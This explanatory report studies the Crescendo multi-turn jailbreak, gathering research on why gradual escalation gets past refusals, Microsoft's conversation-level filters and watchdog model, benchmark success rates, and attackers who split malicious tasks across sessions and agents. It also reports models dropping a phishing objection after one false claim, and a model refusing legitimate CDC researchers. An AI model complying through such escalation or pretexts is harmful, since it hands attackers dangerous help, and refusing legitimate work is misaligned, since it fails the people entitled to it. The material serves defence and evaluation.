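Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart in the model's internal representations as they went on, especially with Crescendo. One would expect the opposite if the model were becoming worse at detecting harm. The researchers also computed a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, as a stand-in for refusal, and found that it was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. They conclude that these attacks may work because the model's internal signs of harm don't lead to a refusal.

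The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's final response, while Husieva and Alvarez measured harmfulness at the end of the user's message, before the model had answered. The most accurate direction in the later study also came from multi-turn conversations. Directions from single-turn prompts, the kind of examples the Microsoft probes learned from, were less reliable. Signs of harm could therefore be present in a form that single-turn probes miss, and perhaps single-turn safety training misses them too.

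Husieva and Alvarez also found that merging a conversation into one user message generally made harm harder to detect, but the Microsoft team saw almost no change. Turn boundaries may therefore affect how the model represents the request more than how it represents the answer.

I would not treat the newer result as a refutation, though.

 

Later messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, which would make the conversations easier to separate even if the model didn't use the difference. The study is correlational because the researchers didn't alter the harmfulness signal to see whether refusals changed.

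### The foot-in-the-door comparison

Russinovich and colleagues' psychological analogy comes from a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) recounts that 52.8% of people who had completed a small request agreed to a much larger one three days later, compared with 22.2% to 33.3% in the comparison groups. One proposed explanation was commitment, a sense of obligation from having completed the first request. Another was that people could no longer justify refusing by telling themselves they never did that sort of thing.

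Researchers at the Wharton School tested seven persuasion techniques on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). One was commitment, which they call foot-in-the-door. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash about making regulated substances. Average compliance was 47% when they asked directly and 83% when the request followed an answered one about a related, easier substance. In their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), commitment raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with requests for a mild insult from 19% to 100%.

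The behavioural pattern does carry over to some models, but the control in the 2026 study was the direct request with no earlier turn. The first exchange might have created something like commitment, or it might just have given the model a relevant example to continue. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, notes that the Wharton team scripted the earlier compliance. If a model is more likely to comply after an answer it never gave, the context explains the result at least as well as commitment does. In the human experiment, by contrast, completing the small request mattered more than agreeing to it.

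Jordan's experiments show that answering an earlier question doesn't always make a model more likely to comply with a later request. Jordan asked nine models for a negative opinion about some class of institutions. When the models first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the final request fell on all nine, by about 18 percentage points on average. This is not a direct test of Crescendo, because the final request was for a judgement rather than dangerous instructions, and the factual question wasn't a smaller version of that request. But it suggests that an earlier answer helps only if it makes the later one a natural continuation.

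Jordan also tried the reverse technique, in which the user makes an excessive request, is refused and then asks for less. Compliance with the smaller request rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 but fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with what they asserted in their previous turn, and that model families differ in how they react to an earlier refusal. A general human-like tendency to give in to persuasion would not easily explain opposite results on the same questions.

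On that account, Crescendo's backtracking gives the attacker another try and also removes the refusal from the text that the model might otherwise continue. Jordan cites a multilingual study in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal. Some of that difference must come from the requests themselves, since requests that are refused at first are probably also the hardest to get answered later.

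## What Microsoft changed in Copilot, and how defences have held since

Three months before publication, Russinovich and colleagues reported Crescendo to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their employer, Microsoft. They sent examples of manual attacks and the Crescendomation program, checked that the reports had arrived and offered to help with fixes. No company complained or asked for more time. One company, which they don't name, worked with them to close gaps in its filters. The researchers also released Crescendomation publicly in PyRIT, Microsoft's open toolkit for testing AI systems, so developers could check new models for the same weakness.

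### Filters that read the whole conversation

Microsoft described its own fixes in April 2024. Its usual input filter had missed Crescendo because it checked one message at a time.

The first fix was to show the filter more text. In the notation used earlier, εᵢ is the user's newest message and cᵢ is everything before it. If d is the detector that scores text for malicious intent, the change was

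$$d(\epsilon_i)\;\longrightarrow\; d(c_i,\epsilon_i)$$

Microsoft found that giving its detectors the earlier turns of a conversation significantly weakened Crescendo, even "without improving the detectors at all". So the detectors could already recognise much of the harm, and had missed it because they never received those turns.

This need not conflict with the finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues that adding earlier turns made the same answer look *more* benign, because their probes measured the target model's internal state and were trained only on single exchanges. A separate detector reads the transcript as text and can pick up the escalation. Husieva and Alvarez's finding that harmful conversations become easier to tell apart as they go on also suggests that the longer text contains a usable signal.

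Microsoft's second addition was an "AI Watchdog", a separate AI system, trained on examples of attacks, that checks both the user's prompts and the model's replies. Microsoft argues that a separate system avoids the influence of malicious instructions. That seems a little too confident, because a detector built on a language model still has to read the attacker's text. However, the attacker now has to get past two systems at once.

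Neither addition fully handles backtracking, which Crescendomation uses after a refusal or a blocked message. A filter that checks only the remaining transcript will miss the earlier failed attempts unless the company keeps its own record of them.

Microsoft says it updated the technology behind its AI products, including the Copilot assistants. It did not publish Crescendo's success rates against Copilot before or after the update, or say how many harmless conversations the new filter blocks. "Significantly reduced" could describe a drop from 60% to 40% or from 60% to 1%, so nobody outside the company can judge from this account how well Copilot resists the attack.

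In the same post, Microsoft reports that a technique called Spotlighting cut an attack's success rate from over 20% to below the level it could detect. Spotlighting defends against instructions hidden in documents, such as commands planted in an email that an innocent user asks an assistant to summarise. It marks the outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The result doesn't apply to Crescendo, because the user is the attacker and there is no outside text to mark.

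### Reminders, and what the paper recommended

Russinovich and colleagues tested two published defences, Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization, by running Crescendomation against GPT-4 on their fifteen tasks with each defence in place. Both defences wrap every user message in a template that reminds the model to put its ethical principles first.

Both defences made some of the harder tasks even harder for the attack, including the explicit sexual task and one about a dangerous toxin. They made little difference to political misinformation or violent fiction. The attack did somewhat better when the researchers allowed it more turns and retries. For example, it then got past Self-Reminder on a task about illegal drugs.

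The paper counts any success rate above zero as a jailbreak of the defended model. Like the binary success rate, this hides partial benefits, because a defence that cut the rate from nine runs in ten to one in ten would still count as broken. The reminders probably share the weakness of the one-message filter. They prompt the model to reconsider a request designed to contain little it would object to.

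The researchers also propose defences that they did not test. Developers could remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model has less of it to reproduce. The researchers concede that some would remain and that retraining existing models is expensive. Filtering the data also wouldn't do much about misinformation, which a model can write without having memorised dangerous instructions.

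Their second proposal is to include Crescendo conversations, generated with Crescendomation, in safety training. This is difficult because the attack adapts to each model's replies. When the researchers replayed questions that had worked on one model against GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, they still worked for most tasks, but less well than an attack tailored to the target. Training on a stored set of conversations would therefore probably help, but developers would need to generate new ones as the model changed.

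The third proposal is to filter both the input and the output. An output filter is useful against Crescendo because it can block a harmful reply even when the prompts that led to it seem innocent. But the researchers warn that misinformation is hard to recognise automatically and that altered spellings can defeat some filters.

More broadly, they advise assuming that any current model will eventually be jailbroken, because people had published jailbreaks soon after every new release. For a product designer, this means testing the output filter as if the model were already willing to write the harmful text, without having to find a jailbreak first.

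Results later in 2024 supported this caution. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024) found that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. Because the multi-turn attacks were also carried out by people rather than programs, the extra turns may explain only part of the gap. Circuit breakers later showed a similar weakness against automated Crescendo attacks.

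### Multi-turn tests in 2026

The broadest recent test comes from the networking company Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have. The results therefore mostly reflect safety training and can't show how well a defence like Microsoft's works.

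| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

These models span the full range of multi-turn results. The five Claude models all fell between 11% and 16%. Cisco concluded in its summary that no model in the group could be "characterized as safe under iterative attack".

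GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5 against single-turn attacks but about twice as badly against multi-turn ones. Letting Grok reason before answering was associated with a 45-point drop in multi-turn attack success, which is larger than most of the differences between companies.

Cisco's two tests evidently used different attacks, so the extra turns can't account for all of the gap between the columns. An attacker with several turns can always open with the best single-turn prompt, so more turns should never make a capable attacker less successful. Yet all three of Amazon's models resisted attacks much better in the multi-turn test.

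The multi-turn figures are also less precise than you would expect from the number of attacks. With about 466 attacks per model, Cisco's formula gives a margin of roughly 4 points either way for GPT-5.4. But those attacks came from only about 97 conversations per model, and if attacks within the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as 9 points. The contrast between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro would still hold, but the order of the Claude models would be meaningless.

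Crescendo was the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies that Conley and Chang compared. It worked in 20.0% of attacks across all the models, while role-play, the most successful, worked in 29.9%. I don't think these figures show that developers have largely fixed the weakness Microsoft reported. A 20% success rate per attack is still high for someone who can try again, and it is within the 18–25% range that MT-JailBench measured for Crescendo on GPT-5. The averages also describe few models well, because the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart within each strategy.

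Cisco chose difficult prompts, so these rates don't estimate how often real users get harmful answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the test.

Models whose weights anyone can download did no better in an earlier Cisco study. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), multi-turn attacks on eight such models succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, and the highest success rate was 92.8%, on Mistral Large-2. Whoever runs an open model also decides whether to add a filter.

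In July 2026, Cisco researchers tried gradual steering on a more dangerous subject, biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they obtained information on the subject from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This is good evidence that the basic approach still worked two years after Microsoft published it, but like the manual trials of 2024, it is little help in estimating how often the approach works. The 88% success rate in the article's headline seems to be the Grok result from the May study, which covered many kinds of harm, and not a rate for biological weapons on any of the three chatbots.

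### Newer models and the cost of stricter filters

Some evidence suggests that newer models are harder to jailbreak over several turns. In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch tested a method in which the user keeps arguing with the model's refusals until it writes explicit sexual content. According to Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), a Chinese report on the tests, the method worked on Claude Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, while Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 resisted it. An independent safety researcher reviewed TechCrunch's procedure and considered it reasonable.

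Opus 4.6 also failed, but it complied with all ten direct requests, so no multi-turn attack was necessary. That is surprising for a model that refused over 96% of Cisco's single-turn prompts. The most likely explanation is that its safety training was much weaker for sexual content than for other categories. The result is also a reason not to read too much into the newer models' success, which covers one method and one kind of content.

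Older models are also still in use, and a fix in the latest model doesn't protect products that run on them. Bianews reports that Opus 3, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were still available through Anthropic's API. On one day in August, Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

0DIN, which makes tools for testing models against known jailbreaks, found a similar improvement across attacks of all kinds. It counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, partway through the testing. Anthropic cited a US government directive, which came after a jailbreak of the model had attracted wide attention. It described that jailbreak as narrow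 and, as Willison (2026) noted, maintained that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak (a single technique that works across many harmful tasks) for its related Mythos model.

Fable 5's lower count is due partly to better safety training and partly to separate content filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers. SecurityWeek reported that, at launch, requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology went to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead.

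After restoring access, Anthropic explained which requests the cybersecurity classifiers block. They sort requests into four groups, from clearly prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known bugs. The two middle groups cover activities that both attackers and defenders carry out, divided by risk. Anthropic aims to block the riskier group until it can better identify legitimate users. It would like to allow most of the less risky group but still blocks "a large fraction" as a safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It does not publish the resulting rates of missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests.

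The wrongly blocked requests matter because attacks are rare. If a share p of conversations are attacks, and a filter catches a share TPR of the attacks but also blocks a share FPR of the harmless conversations, then the share of blocked conversations that really are attacks is

$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

A company can't simply make a whole-conversation filter more sensitive until Crescendo stops working, because the filter would also block too many harmless conversations. Long, harmless discussions of medicine, crime or war also move from general questions to specific ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and that the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Fewer than 1% of the conversations it blocks would then be attacks.

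Defences sometimes block the people with the best reason to ask. Constantin reports that Claude refused to help researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Anthropic has also proposed a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It considers how much capability a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale assumes, as the Crescendo paper advised, that some jailbreaks will succeed. A public method like Crescendo is as easy to find as a jailbreak can be, but it would still get the lowest overall rating if it only unlocked help that attackers could already get elsewhere.

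Tests on finished products suggest that the extra layers can still be bypassed. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, describe an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking the electrical grid and building an explosive. The tests, run on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, each took under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The investigators could have tried many kinds of attack in that time, so the results aren't specific evidence about Crescendo.

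### Attacks spread over several sessions

A filter that checks a whole conversation still checks only that one, and some criminals already spread their work across several. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, studied logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers running AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. One successful method was to split a risky project across several sessions and files so that no single part revealed the overall purpose.

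Each new session empties cᵢ, but the attacker keeps the results and can bring them into the next session as ordinary-looking files, without the discussion that produced them. To catch this, a company would have to connect an account's activity across sessions, and that would fail if the attacker used several accounts or several companies' models. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its safeguards, and such monitoring could in principle make these connections after the fact.

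*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a more organised version of the same idea. The operators of an automated hacking toolkit divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which was given the full objective.

Splitting tasks was one of several methods, and it may not have been the main one. Cisco Talos found that attackers often claimed to own the target systems or called the work a security exercise, and the model complied without checking. In one case, a model first flagged a bulk-email operation as close to phishing, but dropped the objection entirely after the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers. This was a multi-turn failure of a sort, but it took only one false statement and no gradual escalation.

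Another attacker was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as the purpose became clearer, but it had already written the basic tool. Any defence that relies on spotting a pattern over a conversation has this problem, because the early replies may already be useful to the attacker.

These logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and Cisco Talos doesn't estimate how often models refused overall. So the logs are better evidence of which methods work in practice than of how well safeguards perform on average. When a model refused, at least one attacker didn't need to get past its safeguards, because an uncensored model completed the task instead.
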